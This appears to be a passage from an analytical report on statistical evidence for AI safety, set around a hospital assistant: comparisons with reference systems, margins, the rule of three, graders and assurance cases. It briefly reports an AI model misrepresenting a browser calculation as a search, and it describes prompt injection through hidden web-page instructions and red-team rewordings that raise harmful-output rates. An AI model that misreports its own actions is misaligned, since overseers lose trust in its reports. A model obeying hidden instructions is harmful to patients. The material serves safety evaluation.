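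A model can therefore become a reference without a full assessment if it is old enough, much like a medical device from before 1976. The other conditions still apply, so a developer can't keep using an old model as a reference after learning that it is dangerous. But having no grounds for concern is weaker evidence than the proven record that the rail regulation requires. The knowledge condition makes it difficult to use a competitor's model, because the chapter assumes sufficient knowledge only if the developer built the reference or has all the information needed to assess it fully, including its parameters.

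The new model must then meet three conditions of its own:

- The developer foresees no materially different way in which the risk could arise.
- The model's scores are no higher than the reference's, within a negligible margin of error, on relevant benchmarks of general capabilities and of capabilities specific to the risk. The developer may disregard minor increases that do not materially raise the risk.
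- No known difference in capabilities, tendencies or safeguards, and no other reasonable ground, suggests a material increase in risk.

Passing benchmark scores are necessary but not sufficient to justify use. Every relevant score has to pass, so a high score on one benchmark can't make up for a low score on another, as it could in a weighted average.

Lower scores count as safer here because a model that knows less about viruses gives less help to someone who wants to make a weapon. A hospital assistant is usually safer when it scores higher, so the hospital could use the same form of rule but would need to compare rates of dangerous errors instead of capabilities.

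A model that qualifies exempts its developer from several duties:

| Normal duty | When the exemption applies |
|---|---|
| Have independent outside experts evaluate the model | The model qualifies for the risk in question |
| Give outside evaluators free access after release | The model qualifies for the risk in question |
| Update the report on a top model at least every six months | The model qualifies for every identified risk |
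| Publish a summary of the model's report, where needed to assess or reduce risk | The model is similarly safe or safer |
| Publish a summary of the company's safety framework, where needed for the same purpose | All the company's models are similarly safe or safer |

The developer must still decide whether the model's risks are acceptable and explain in its report how the model and the reference meet the conditions. So in practice, the comparison mainly reduces outside scrutiny. This is a drawback, because outside evaluators are well placed to notice when a developer has misjudged the comparison.

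If the reference later loses its status, the developer has six months to find another or take on the full duties, so the exemptions can outlast their justification. But a hospital that discovers its old assistant missed emergencies should immediately review every version it approved by comparison with that assistant.

The chapter also exempts a developer from the commitment on protecting a model from theft if the model is less capable than at least one that anyone can download. This reasoning holds even if the downloadable model is dangerous, because a thief would gain little by stealing a weaker one. It supports a claim that theft would add little risk, which is different from a claim that the model is acceptably safe.

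### How much worse still counts as "no worse"

Medical researchers have a formal test for the third premise, the non-inferiority trial. YHEC (2021), a health economics consultancy, says such a trial aims to show that a new technology is not less effective than an existing one by a clinically important amount, called the margin (δ). The new technology passes if the confidence interval for its shortfall in effectiveness lies entirely below δ.

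This is a much stricter test than finding no significant difference. Suppose the hospital tests two versions of its assistant on 200 conversations each and finds 4 unsafe replies from the old version and 8 from the new one. The difference is not statistically significant, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 1.3 percentage points better to 5.3 points worse, so the new version fails if the margin is 1 point.

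Lee and colleagues use a margin when they compare a system with a baseline that nobody has fully validated. But for updates, their template requires only "no statistically significant degradation" from the previous version or an alternative system. A developer could meet that condition by running a test too small to detect degradation.

Medicine offers no ready-made margin for safety. FDA's *Non-Inferiority Clinical Trials* (2016) covers evidence of a drug's effectiveness, and Rho's *FDA Guidance on Non-Inferiority Clinical Trials to Establish Effectiveness* notes that it gives no recommendations for evaluating safety with non-inferiority trials. Margins for effectiveness are also disputed. Citeline's *Final Guidance On Non-Inferiority Studies Lacks Industry-Sought Changes* reports that drug companies considered the definition of the clinical margin vague and subjective, and that the FDA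 kept it. The European Medicines Agency's draft *Guideline on non-inferiority and equivalence comparisons in clinical trials* (2025), intended to replace its older guideline on choosing the margin, was open for comment until May 2026.

The hospital can calculate the largest margin it could defend, which is the gap between the reference system's rate and the acceptance criterion, after allowing for uncertainty in both. If the criterion is 1 missed emergency per 100,000 conversations and the old assistant's estimated rate is 0.8, but the data can't rule out 0.95, the largest defensible margin is 0.05, not 0.2.

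The reference system's record can also go out of date. X7CPR's *FDA publishes final guidance on non-inferiority trials to establish effectiveness* describes the concern that earlier conclusions about an established drug may no longer hold when a new drug reaches the market based on them. An assistant's record could similarly lose its value if the hospital changes its fasting rules or starts treating sicker patients.

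The "safety margin" in the EU chapter makes it harder for a new model to qualify, because developers have to leave room for measurement error and missing information about the reference. The non-inferiority margin δ has the opposite effect, because it allows the new model to be slightly worse than the reference.

### How small losses add up

A small margin can permit a large increase in risk if each version becomes the reference for the next. If ten updates are each 5% worse than the last, the total risk is 1.05¹⁰ = 1.63 times the original, or 63% higher. The table starts from the hospital's rate of 0.8 missed emergencies per 100,000 conversations:

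| Updates | Risk relative to the original | Missed emergencies per 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| 1 | 1.05 | 0.84 |
| 4 | 1.22 | 0.97 |
| 5 | 1.28 | 1.02 |
| 10 | 1.63 | 1.30 |
| 20 | 2.65 | 2.12 |

The fifth update exceeds the limit of 1 per 100,000, although every version passed its comparison with the one before. The hospital would need a margin of about 2.2% per update to keep ten such updates within the limit. Many updates will make the assistant safer, but comparisons between consecutive versions can't reveal a slow decline if each step is within the margin.

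The hospital can prevent this by comparing every version with the original. If it keeps the 5% margin, the permitted rate never rises above 0.84, however many updates there are. The hospital should still compare each version with the previous one to catch sudden deterioration. If the supplier withdraws the original, the hospital can use the original's measured rate as the reference, provided that it can measure the new version in the same way.

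The rail regulation partly guards against drift. When a company decides whether a change is significant enough to need the full risk assessment, it must also consider all recent safety-related changes that it had judged insignificant. The 510(k) procedure, by contrast, has no fixed reference, since a device that passed by comparison can become the reference for another. The EU chapter also appears to allow chains of comparisons, because it does not explicitly bar a similarly safe model from becoming a reference once its developer has completed the full assessment. Each step could include a minor increase in capability.

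A fixed reference can become too lenient as standards improve, so the hospital should replace it when a safer one is available, much as AILuminate's reference is expected to improve over time. The hospital must not replace the reference with a less safe system just because that system is newer.

### People as the reference

For many tasks, the system already in use is a group of people. Lee and colleagues applied their comparative template to a government pilot in which GPT-4o replaced one of two human reviewers who scored suppliers' bids. No bid had a correct score, so the researchers measured how consistent the reviewers were on 200 synthetic cases. Inconsistency averaged 3.0% between two people and 2.8% between a person and the AI. They concluded that the government could safely adopt the AI-based process.

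The comparison is sensible in that it covers whole processes, with a human reviewer in both. But the figures support a much weaker conclusion. If inconsistency means the share of cases on which reviewers disagreed, a gap of 0.2 percentage points is less than half a case out of 200. Consistent reviews can also be wrong, since the AI and the person might both favour a well-written bid from an unreliable supplier. Lee and colleagues define risk to include security, privacy and fairness, among other things, but report rates only for inconsistency.

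Their use of the margin is also confusing. They set a threshold of 5% for the difference between the two processes, but compare it with the AI process's inconsistency rate of 2.8%. A margin of 5 percentage points on the difference would have allowed the AI process an inconsistency rate of 8%, more than two and a half times the human rate. If 5% is instead a limit on the AI process's own rate, it would be an acceptance criterion that the system could meet without any comparison with people.

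A hospital that wanted to compare its assistant with the nurses on its phone line would first have to find out how often the nurses make mistakes. It would need to give both the same questions and have clinicians judge the answers without knowing who wrote them. It would also have to choose the right nurses and working conditions for the comparison, because an experienced nurse on a quiet morning may do much better than a tired one at night. Nurses can also ask a colleague when they are unsure, so a test that denied them that help would make the assistant look better than it is.

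Even a fair comparison of overall error rates can hide failures that only the model makes. Lee and colleagues mention prompt injection, in which text that the model reads contains instructions that change its behaviour. A patient might paste in a web page with hidden instructions to recommend a product instead of a doctor. Suppose the clinicians find these numbers of unsafe answers per 10,000:

| Type of failure | Nurses | Assistant |
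|---|---|---|
| Errors that both make | 10 | 6 |
| Errors caused by hidden instructions | 0 | 2 |
| Total | 10 | 8 |

The assistant is safer overall, but the nurses' record provides no reason to accept the risk from hidden instructions. The rail regulation would require separate evidence for a hazard the reference system doesn't cover. A medical device could not pass by comparison if it raised different safety questions, nor could an AI model if it created a materially different way for a risk to arise. The hospital would likewise have to test this hazard directly against a separate limit.

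The same error can also reach more patients when a model makes it than when a person does. A nurse who misremembers a fasting rule misleads only the patients who speak to her, and a colleague may soon correct her. An assistant with the same wrong rule may mislead every patient who asks until someone notices. Two systems with the same average error rate can therefore differ greatly in how many patients a single error harms, so the hospital needs to limit that number as well as the average rate.

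## How much testing a claim about rare harm needs

A hospital without an acceptable reference system has to test its assistant directly against the acceptance criterion. If clinicians read the assistant's replies to thousands of patients' questions and find none unsafe, the hospital needs to work out how low a violation rate it can claim.

### The rule of three

If each reply is unsafe with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance that *n* replies are all safe is (1 − *p*)^*n*. By convention, the hospital rules out any rate that would produce a clean test less than 5% of the time. The highest rate it can't rule out satisfies

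(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = −2.996. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*, so

*p* ≈ 3 ÷ *n*

If a test finds no harmful outputs among n, the rule of three puts the 95% upper limit on the rate of harmful outputs at about 3/n. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies this rule to safety tests of AI models. To support a limit of 1 in 10,000, a test needs 29,956 outputs, all of them clean. AdvBench, a popular set of 520 harmful prompts, can't support a limit below about 1 in 174, even if the model passes every one.

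| Limit on the violation rate | Clean outputs needed | Violations in ten million outputs at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 100,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 10,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 1,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 100 |

The last column shows why a good comparative result can offer little reassurance. An assistant with a 1% violation rate, half its rival's, still produces 100,000 violations in ten million outputs. To be 95% confident that the rate is below one in ten million, the hospital would need to see 30 million outputs without a violation, three times as many as the assistant will send.

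An assistant's failure rate has to be well below the limit for it to have a good chance of completing the test without a failure. With 30,000 outputs and a limit of 1 in 10,000, an assistant with half the permitted rate passes 22% of the time, and one with a tenth of it passes 74% of the time. The hospital could allow one failure, but it would then need to test about 47,000 outputs.

Comparisons can need even more data. Kaur calculates that an 80% chance of detecting a halving of a 1% violation rate requires about 3,700 prompts per system, whereas 299 outputs with no violations are enough to support a claim that the rate is at most 1%.

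### What weakens the bound

If a grader has a detection rate *d*, the probability that an output is unsafe and gets flagged is *dp*, so the bound rises to 3 ÷ (*dn*). At a detection rate of 90%, a limit of 1 in 10,000 takes about 33,000 clean outputs instead of 30,000. This assumes that clinicians check every flag and dismiss the false alarms, and that the grader catches 90% of the failures this assistant actually produces. If the grader never recognises a certain kind of failure, no number of clean outputs can put an upper bound on its rate.

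Similar prompts also provide less evidence than the same number of independent prompts. Test designers often write many versions of the same question, and a model that handles one version safely will probably handle the others safely too. The formula for the effective number of graders also applies to each group of similar prompts. With groups of 25 and a correlation of just 0.1 within each group, 30,000 prompts provide about as much evidence as 8,800 independent ones, and the bound on the failure rate rises from 1 in 10,000 to about 3.4 in 10,000. Kaur warns that the formula is only approximate for rare failures and recommends a statistical model of the groups.

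Sampling several replies to each prompt creates the same problem. Anthropic's report on Claude 2 described a test of 328 prompts with five replies each, in which four of the prompts produced at least one harmful reply. The report does not give the number of harmful replies among the 1,640, so readers cannot calculate the rate per reply.

The bound also applies only to the kinds of input tested. When Kaur compared AdvBench and another set of harmful prompts with 9,089 real queries to chatbots, the test prompts were about three times as similar to each other as to the real queries. The test prompts may still resemble real attacks, but a sample of ordinary queries can't show whether they do. For the hospital, a small gap in coverage can make even a large test insufficient. If 1% of patients' questions are of a kind the test left out, and the assistant answers one in 20 of those dangerously,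 its overall violation rate is at least 5 in 10,000, however many other questions it answered safely.

### Testing where failures can occur

The hospital can often save work by testing only conversations in which the failure is possible. Suppose it allows one missed emergency per 100,000 conversations, and one conversation in 1,000 involves an emergency. The assistant can then miss at most one emergency in 100, and a test of about 300 emergencies without a miss would support the claim that it stays within that limit. A test of 300,000 ordinary conversations would also contain about 300 emergencies, and the other conversations would add almost no evidence.

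The 300 cases must resemble the emergencies that patients report, including vague ones that nobody recognised at the time, which are the hardest to collect. The hospital also needs a reliable estimate of how common emergencies are, because the permitted miss rate halves if emergencies are twice as common.

An attempt by skilled attackers can also provide more evidence than an ordinary prompt. In Kaur's illustrative example, a team succeeds against 90% of dangerous systems but only 10% of acceptable ones. If one attempt by this team fails, the odds that the system is acceptable rise ninefold. With ordinary prompts, it would take about 4,400 without a violation to raise the odds ninefold that the violation rate is 1 in 2,000 rather than 1 in 1,000. But if the team also succeeds against 90% of acceptable systems, its failure provides no evidence. The hospital therefore needs to know how the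 team performs against systems already known to be dangerous or acceptable. It must also count a hundred attempts that build on each other as one trial.

### Failure rates too low to test

Engineers reached the limits of this kind of testing long before language models. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, consider an aircraft system that must have at most a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. At that rate, the average time to failure would be about ten billion hours, or more than a million years. Testing 10,000 copies at once would still take 114 years, on average, to produce a single failure.

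Butler and Finelli allow an exception for systems that receive inputs slowly in use but can be tested quickly. If a system gets one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, the expected testing time falls to 1.3 years. A hospital assistant is closer to this case, because a computer can put thousands of questions to it at once. But someone still has to judge the answers, which Butler and Finelli point out often takes longer than running the program. At ten minutes each, clinicians would need 50,000 hours to judge 300,000 replies. The hospital could therefore test its limit in principle, but probably only with an automated grader or a more selective test.

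Finding and fixing failures doesn't remove the need for long testing. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, analysed data from a command and control system whose developers fixed faults as they appeared. After 40 failures, the total testing time was 22 times the estimated average time to the next failure, and after 130 failures it was 70 times the new estimate. Testing tends to reveal the most frequent faults first, so later faults take longer to find and fixing them improves reliability less. A fix can also introduce a new fault, and the only direct evidence that it hasn't is another long period without failures. A hospital that changes its assistant after a failure therefore can't simply add the failure-free replies from before the change to those from after it.

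### How much prior evidence can help

The rule of three ignores everything the hospital knew before the test. Bayesian statistics can include that knowledge by starting with a probability distribution for the failure rate and updating it with the results. Littlewood and Strigini use a gamma distribution with parameters *a* and *b*. After *n* clean conversations, the chance that the next *m* will also be clean is

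((*b* + *n*) ÷ (*b* + *n* + *m*))^*a*

With no useful prior evidence, *a* is 1 and *b* is 0. In that case, after 30,000 clean conversations, the next 30,000 have a 50% chance of all being clean, but the next ten million have only a 0.3% chance.

If *a* stays at 1, *b* acts as a count of earlier clean conversations, and the 95% bound becomes 3 ÷ (*b* + *n*). Prior evidence worth 270,000 clean conversations would cut the test needed to support a limit of 1 in 100,000 from 300,000 conversations to 30,000. The 270,000 would be hard to justify, and nine-tenths of the evidence would come from what the hospital believed before the test.

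A supplier's good record is weaker evidence than it may seem. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that after *n* successes in *n* similar projects, starting from ignorance, the expected probability of another success is (*n* + 1) ÷ (*n* + 2). After five safe versions in a row, the sixth would have an 86% chance of being safe. Even this assumes that the projects are comparable, and there is no accepted measure of how similar two pieces of software are. Littlewood and Strigini expect that combining a supplier's record with test results will support somewhat stronger claims, but not claims of extremely high reliability. Later experience gives little reason for optimistic prior beliefs. Strigini (2025) observes in *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight* that expensive analyses which find accidents sufficiently improbable are often wrong.

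More modest evidence can still save a lot of testing. Suppose the hospital considers using a dangerous assistant 100 times as bad as delaying a good one, and wants to distinguish a violation rate of 1 in 10,000 from half that rate. By Kaur's method, it needs about 92,000 clean outputs if it starts with even odds. If sound evidence already favours the lower rate by ten to one, about 46,000 are enough.

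Another option is to require less of the software. Littlewood and Strigini cite British nuclear guidance under which nobody could claim that safety-critical software fails less than once in 10,000 demands. The plant needed separate safeguards to achieve anything better. Similarly, if an independent check catches nine in ten of the emergencies the assistant misses, the assistant may miss ten times as many as it could without the check. That catch rate must hold for the emergencies the assistant misses, which may also be the hardest for the check to detect.

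### Forecasting from the riskiest questions

Most tests record one reply per prompt, although the same prompt can produce a safe reply one time and a dangerous one the next. For Llama 3.1 8B, *The Instability of Safety* (2025) found that the verdict on a single reply matched the majority verdict on 20 replies for 92.5% of prompts. Even the majority verdict is a poor guide to rare harm, because a prompt that produces one dangerous reply in 20 still counts as safe.

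Several recent methods instead estimate the probability that each question will get a harmful reply. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) uses these probabilities to forecast *q*, the probability of harm for the worst question in a much larger set. Each time the number of questions grows tenfold, −ln *q* shrinks by roughly the same factor. The paper extrapolates this pattern from the ten riskiest test questions.

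For example, suppose the worst question in 100 has a *q* of 0.001%, and the worst in 1,000 has a *q* of 0.01%. Then −ln *q* falls from 11.5 to 9.2, a factor of 0.8. Applying the same factor for each of the next two tenfold increases brings it to 5.9, so the forecast for the worst question in 100,000 is about 0.28%.

When Jones and colleagues used 900 questions to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of their forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all the set sizes they tried, about a third of the forecasts were too low. In most of these experiments, they measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence, because measuring every harmful reply would have taken far more computation. They also assumed that the questions in use would come from the same distribution as the test questions. A tenfold error may be acceptable for an early warning, but it could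 easily put a hospital over its limit.

### Sampling from a deliberately unsafe model

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, estimate the probability of harm for a single question more cheaply. They alter the model's internal activity to make harmful replies more common, sample from the altered version, and give each harmful reply a weight:

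weight = probability under the real model ÷ probability under the altered model

The average weight, counting safe replies as zero, estimates the real model's probability of harm. If half of 500 replies are harmful and each has a weight of 1 in 5,000, the estimate is 1 in 10,000. Ordinary sampling of 500 replies would probably have produced no harmful ones. The method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than ordinary sampling to reach similar estimates.

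Testing a question once can miss harmful answers that repeated tries or different wording would expose. Llama 3.1 8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of 313 harmful questions when it answered each once with its most likely words, but it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them when it answered each 10,000 times with normal randomness. For one question about spreading xenophobic attitudes, the most harmful of 25 ordinary rewordings raised the estimated probability of a harmful answer from the model Phi-4 from about one in a million to 19%. A hospital therefore can't test one wording of a question about chest pain and assume that the result holds for the others.

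In *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) trained an altered model to produce the rare event more often while otherwise staying close to the original. They estimated probabilities as low as one in a billion. In the setting where results were easiest to verify, the method was over 800 times as efficient as ordinary sampling for events rarer than one in ten million. Even there, 5% of the estimates were typically off by a factor of about 16 or more. The experiments used small models and events that a computer could check exactly, such as whether a particular word fragment appeared.

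Both methods require access to the model's internals, which a hospital usually doesn't have. They can also miss a type of failure that the altered model rarely produces. The estimate will then usually be too low, and this may not be apparent from the samples. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their checks can't rule this out.

### Replaying real conversations

In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) start from real use instead. At OpenAI, they took conversations with an older model, cut each one off after a user message, and had a new model write the next reply. Automated graders counted 20 kinds of misbehaviour in these replies, then in real conversations after the new model's release.

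Most forecasts were within a factor of two to five of the later rates. The largest error for GPT-5.4 was for cases where the model used the web browser as a calculator but presented this as a search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the later rate was 35.2. Overall, the forecasts for this model were no more accurate than assuming that its predecessor's rates would continue, partly because many rates hardly changed. In the 11 categories where rates changed by at least half, the forecast was closer than the predecessor's rate in 8. The same graders counted failures for both the forecasts and the later rates, so these comparisons can't reveal failures that the graders always miss.

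The replayed conversations also seemed much less like tests than traditional evaluations did. A detector classified at least 98.9% of traditional evaluations as tests, compared with about 5% of real conversations and a similar share of the replays.

A hospital could test a new version of its assistant by replaying the old version's conversations, if patients' privacy allowed it. This would largely solve the problem of unrealistic questions, but there would still be too few conversations to detect rare failures. Williams and colleagues note that a failure that occurs once in ten million conversations is unlikely to appear in a replay of one million. Even if the hospital replayed 20,000 independent conversations and found no unsafe replies, it couldn't claim a violation rate below about 1 in 6,700.

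## The evidence an assurance case would require

The York pre-operative tool is a useful test of what an assurance case needs because a single omission can harm a patient and the tool already produces a comparative score. Clegg and colleagues say that in real use it would count as a medical device and need a full safety audit. They did not write an assurance case for it, so the one below is an illustration with invented limits.

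### A skeleton case for the pre-operative tool

The top claim is that the tool is acceptably safe as an aid to the hospital's pre-assessment clinic, for adults having planned surgery under general anaesthetic. The context specifies the version of the language model, its instructions, the record systems it reads and the staff who use the tool. An anaesthetist still assesses every patient on the morning of surgery. The case does not cover children or emergency operations.

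A critical omission is a risk that appears in the patient's record and should change the anaesthetic or delay the operation, but is missing from the tool's brief. The acceptance criterion is that at most one patient in 10,000 reaches the operating theatre with an unnoticed critical omission. If anaesthetists notice nine in ten of these omissions, the tool can make a critical omission in at most one brief in 1,000.

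| Sub-claim | Evidence for it | Can a comparative score supply it? | What would defeat it |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Hazards:** the team has found the serious hazards and set a requirement for each | Workshops with anaesthetists, nurses, surgeons and oncologists; past incidents; known failures of language models | No, though a disagreement between two briefs may point to a hazard the team missed | An incident of a kind that is not on the list |
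| **Critical omissions:** at most one brief in 1,000 has one | Clinicians' comparison of briefs with complete records | Only if the reference system's own rate is known and acceptable | A measured rate above the limit, or a count that relied on the agents' extracts |
| **Grader reliability:** the adjudicator catches a known share of critical omissions | Tests on real and planted omissions, with results for each type | No; agreement with another grader may reflect a shared blind spot | An omission from both briefs that still scores 100 |
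| **Match between test and use:** the test records resemble those of future patients | A random sample of the hospital's own records, including old letters and scans | No | A new patient group, record system or way of using the tool |
| **Human review:** anaesthetists notice nine in ten critical omissions | Trials with ordinary staff, time pressure and planted omissions | Partly, by comparing staff with and without the tool | Staff who stop reading the record when the dashboard is green |
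| **Monitoring:** the hospital notices deterioration and can withdraw the tool | Random audits, incident reports, a log of versions and a rehearsed shutdown | Yes, for detecting a change between versions | A model update that nobody announced |

The rows depend on each other. If the hospital uses an automated grader to count omissions, the count is only as accurate as the grader, and it applies only to patients like those in the test.

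### Hazards and omissions outside the score

The York team derived its risk categories from a small set of patient records and then shortened the lists of quality gates. The kidney specialist kept only two gates, one for potassium and one for blood clotting. Shorter lists made the specialists' briefs much more consistent, but a hazard without a gate can't trigger the cap on the score. A hospital that tuned the tool for consistent scores could weaken the first row of its assurance case.

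Habli and colleagues argue that confidence in the list of hazards needs its own supporting argument, covering how the team generated, reviewed and updated the list. For this tool, the argument might record that an oncologist took part and raised bleomycin. Test results can't replace this argument, because a test counts only the failures that someone has defined.

The team also has to study how staff work in practice. Habli and colleagues describe a model of how intensive-care staff give drugs through a drip. The written procedure requires a prescription first, but in an emergency a nurse may have to start before the doctor has written one. A new system that required the prescription could delay treatment. In the pre-operative clinic, a nurse, a surgeon or the oncologist's treatment summary may reveal a past course of bleomycin. Replacing the nurse's reading of the record with the tool would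 remove one of the checks that made the old process safe.

To measure the omission rate, someone has to read whole records. If one patient in ten has a critical risk on record, the tool may miss at most one in 100 of those patients, and checking about 300 of their records without finding a miss would support that limit. The hospital must find these patients by some route other than the tool, such as pharmacy data on chemotherapy. Otherwise the sample will leave out the patients whose risks the tool overlooks. Extra software safeguards don't remove the need for this work, since Clegg and colleagues cite a study in which such safeguards substantially reduced omissions but did not eliminate them.

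### The grader as part of the product

The adjudicator warns the anaesthetist about a doubtful brief, and its scores could also serve as evidence that the tool is safe. If they were used that way, the tool would be partly evaluating its own output.

Published studies provide little evidence that an assurance case could rely on. Of the 49 healthcare studies that Li and colleagues reviewed, 36 did not test their graders for bias. None tested whether the graders judged severity correctly or whether their verdicts stayed stable over time. Thirteen used no human experts, and the other 36 used a median of three.

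High agreement between automated graders and clinicians would help, but clinicians do not always agree with each other. On the medical benchmark MedHELM, a panel of automated graders agreed with clinicians at 0.47, where 1 is perfect agreement, and the clinicians agreed with each other at 0.43. The graders did as well as could be expected, but a hospital could hardly base a limit of one in 1,000 on such uncertain labels. It would need to ask a narrower question, such as whether the brief mentions a drug that the record contains.

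Planted omissions are a more direct test. The hospital can take records that contain a known critical risk, delete the risk from both briefs and the extracts, and count how often the adjudicator detects the omission. The adjudicator in the York design can't do this because it never sees the full record, so the hospital would have to change the design before it could support this row.

### Realistic records, reviewers and updates

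The model that scores best on tidy records may not be the most accurate on messy ones. Habli and colleagues give an example in which adding haze to pictures changed which image classifier was the most accurate. Old scans and unusual abbreviations could similarly change which model reads patient records most accurately, so the hospital should report results separately for each type of record.

In the human-review row, the most useful comparison is between two ways of working. One group of anaesthetists could assess a set of records with the tool, and another group could assess the same records without it. If the group with the tool noticed fewer of the planted risks, the tool would be doing harm even if most of its briefs were good. This could easily happen. Clegg and colleagues point out that an anaesthetist might assume a brief checked by several agents contains no critical errors. Matching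 the copied extracts to the briefs is also slow. Habli and colleagues add that people in some workplaces may not feel free to disagree with an AI system.

The result depends heavily on the share of omissions that anaesthetists notice. If they noticed only half instead of nine in ten, five patients in 10,000 would reach the theatre with an unnoticed omission, which is five times the limit.

Monitoring is difficult because the hospital may not control the model. Lee and colleagues note that outside suppliers can update a model without notice, which undermines the assumption that a system stays the same after its assessment. The hospital could require a fixed version in the contract, or advance notice of updates and time to repeat the tests. It also needs random audits, since incident reports alone will miss many omissions. If a patient develops lung damage after surgery, staff may never trace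 it to a line missing from a brief.

### When every claim has to hold

In this literature, confidence is the probability that an assessor gives to a claim being true, and doubt is the remaining probability. If the top claim depends on every sub-claim being true, the doubts about the sub-claims can add up. With six sub-claims and 5% doubt about each, the doubt about the top claim could be as high as 30%. To keep it to 5%, the hospital would need less than 1% doubt about each sub-claim.

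Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, no longer recommend this sum for general use, because it gives very low confidence in any large case and depends little on how the argument works. They keep it for some arguments in which every part is necessary. For claims about separate hazards, they prefer an average weighted by risk. If three groups of hazards account for 60%, 30% and 10% of the risk, and confidence in the corresponding claims is 90%, 95% and 80%, the overall figure is 90.5%. Like a weighted safety score, this average can hide poor evidence about one grave hazard.

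The same difficulty arises outside hospitals. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) examined part of a case about the misuse of AI for cyberattacks, in which every claim had to hold. It suggests that high confidence would be very hard to reach even for individual claims, and harder still for a whole case. Supporting the same claim with several different arguments might help.

### Two lines of evidence for the same claim

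Engineers call this a multi-legged argument. The safety case for the Sizewell B nuclear power station used a two-legged one to support a claim about its protection system software. Bloomfield and Littlewood (2004), in *On the use of diverse arguments to increase confidence in dependability claims*, describe each leg as some evidence plus the assumptions needed to interpret it. They call two legs independent if each gives 90% confidence in a claim and together they give 99%. They consider this unlikely in practice.

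More evidence of the same kind soon stops helping if the assumptions behind it are doubtful. For example, suppose a protection system handles 4,603 test demands without a failure. This supports a failure rate below one in 1,000 with 99% confidence, provided that the test represents real use. If the assessor is only 99% sure that it does, the total doubt about that claim can be about 2% instead of 1%. Further tests can reduce only the half of that doubt that comes from chance.

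A shared grader has the same effect. Suppose the hospital thinks it equally likely that the tool never makes a critical omission and that it makes one in every 100 briefs. Suppose also that each automated grader has a separate 10% chance of being blind to these omissions and otherwise catches them all. Every test below comes back clean:

| Evidence | Remaining doubt about the tool |
|---|---|
| 300 briefs, grader A | 13% |
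| The same, plus 300 new briefs with grader A | 9% |
| The same 300 briefs with graders A and B | 6% |
| 300 briefs with grader A, plus 300 new ones with grader B | 2% |
| 300 briefs with grader A, plus 300 new ones that clinicians check against full records without error | 0.7% |

The doubt never falls below 9%, however many more briefs grader A passes, because a grader that can't detect the failure would pass them all. Using grader B on the same briefs reduces the doubt more, but it can't reveal a failure on a kind of patient who was not among the 300. The figures for grader B are also optimistic, since language models tend to miss the same errors. So a concordance score and a benchmark result from the same grader should count as roughly one line of evidence, and so should two scores from one test set.

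Littlewood and Wright (2007), in *The Use of Multi-legged Arguments to Increase Confidence in Safety Claims*, analysed a similar problem with a probability model. One leg of the argument was a test that found no failures, which might be misleading if the "oracle" that judged the results was faulty. The other was a proof that the program met its specification, which might itself be wrong. In one example, each leg alone left 12% doubt and the two together left 4.5%, whereas fully independent legs would have left about 1.4%. In another example, where faults in the oracle and the specification tended to occur together, adding the proof reduced the doubt only from 7.4% to 6.2%.

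Good results can even reduce confidence. Littlewood and Wright found a set of starting beliefs under which 17,921 tests without a failure lowered confidence in the system from 99.6% to 66.8%. A very long run without failures may mean that the system is good or that the oracle misses failures, and doubts about the oracle can reduce confidence in the system. They searched for such cases deliberately and take no position on whether real experts hold beliefs like these. Still, if the adjudicator gives almost every brief a high score for a year, the hospital should have the adjudicator tested.

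The case also needs a reason to believe that its lines of evidence are independent. In an example from Bloomfield and Rushby, one method leaves 5% doubt and another leaves 10%. If they are independent, the combined doubt is 5% × 10% = 0.5%. If the assessor is only 90% confident that the methods are different enough, the calculated overall confidence is about 89.5%, which is lower than the 95% from the better method alone. An assessor who can't defend independence would do better to count only the stronger line, which is Bloomfield and Rushby's cautious rule for overlapping evidence.

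A clinicians' audit of full records would be a good second line of evidence for the York tool. So would a conventional program that searches pharmacy data for bleomycin and a few other drugs, although it covers far fewer risks.

Such calculations are only as good as the judgements that go into them. Bloomfield and Rushby recall that before the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, managers relied on numerical risk estimates although engineers had serious concerns about its seals in cold weather. Their earlier paper, *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases* (2024), puts probability alongside three other checks: whether the logic is sound, whether the argument survives attempts to defeat it, and what risks remain. The hospital could use the numbers to find its weakest row and leave the final decision to people who have examined all four checks.

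### Three frameworks and what they ask for

Habli and colleagues' BIG (balanced, integrated and grounded) argument has four linked parts. The ethics argument covers whether benefits, remaining risks and limits on people's autonomy are distributed fairly among everyone affected. The system argument covers hazards and safeguards, inside and outside the intended conditions of use. Below these are two arguments, one about a model built for one purpose and one about a general-purpose model. The York tool would need all four because it adapts a general model to one clinical task. Its ethics argument would need to address whether the tool misses more risks for some groups of patients, such as those whose records are in several hospitals. The skeleton case leaves this question out.

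Their examples do include comparisons. A satellite system for detecting wildfires has two fixed requirements, to find 95% of active fires and to report each within three hours of its start. For false alarms, it must do no worse than the existing alert service, which averages 52 a month. This comparison works as a requirement because the existing service's false alarm rate is known.

Another of their examples shows the limits of comparison. An AI system for treating sepsis recommended a sudden large change in a drug dose in 35% of cases, compared with 3% for clinicians. After the researchers changed its training, the figure fell to 8%. That is a large improvement, but it is still almost three times the clinicians' rate. Whether 8% is acceptable depends on how many of those changes would harm a patient and who would stop them.

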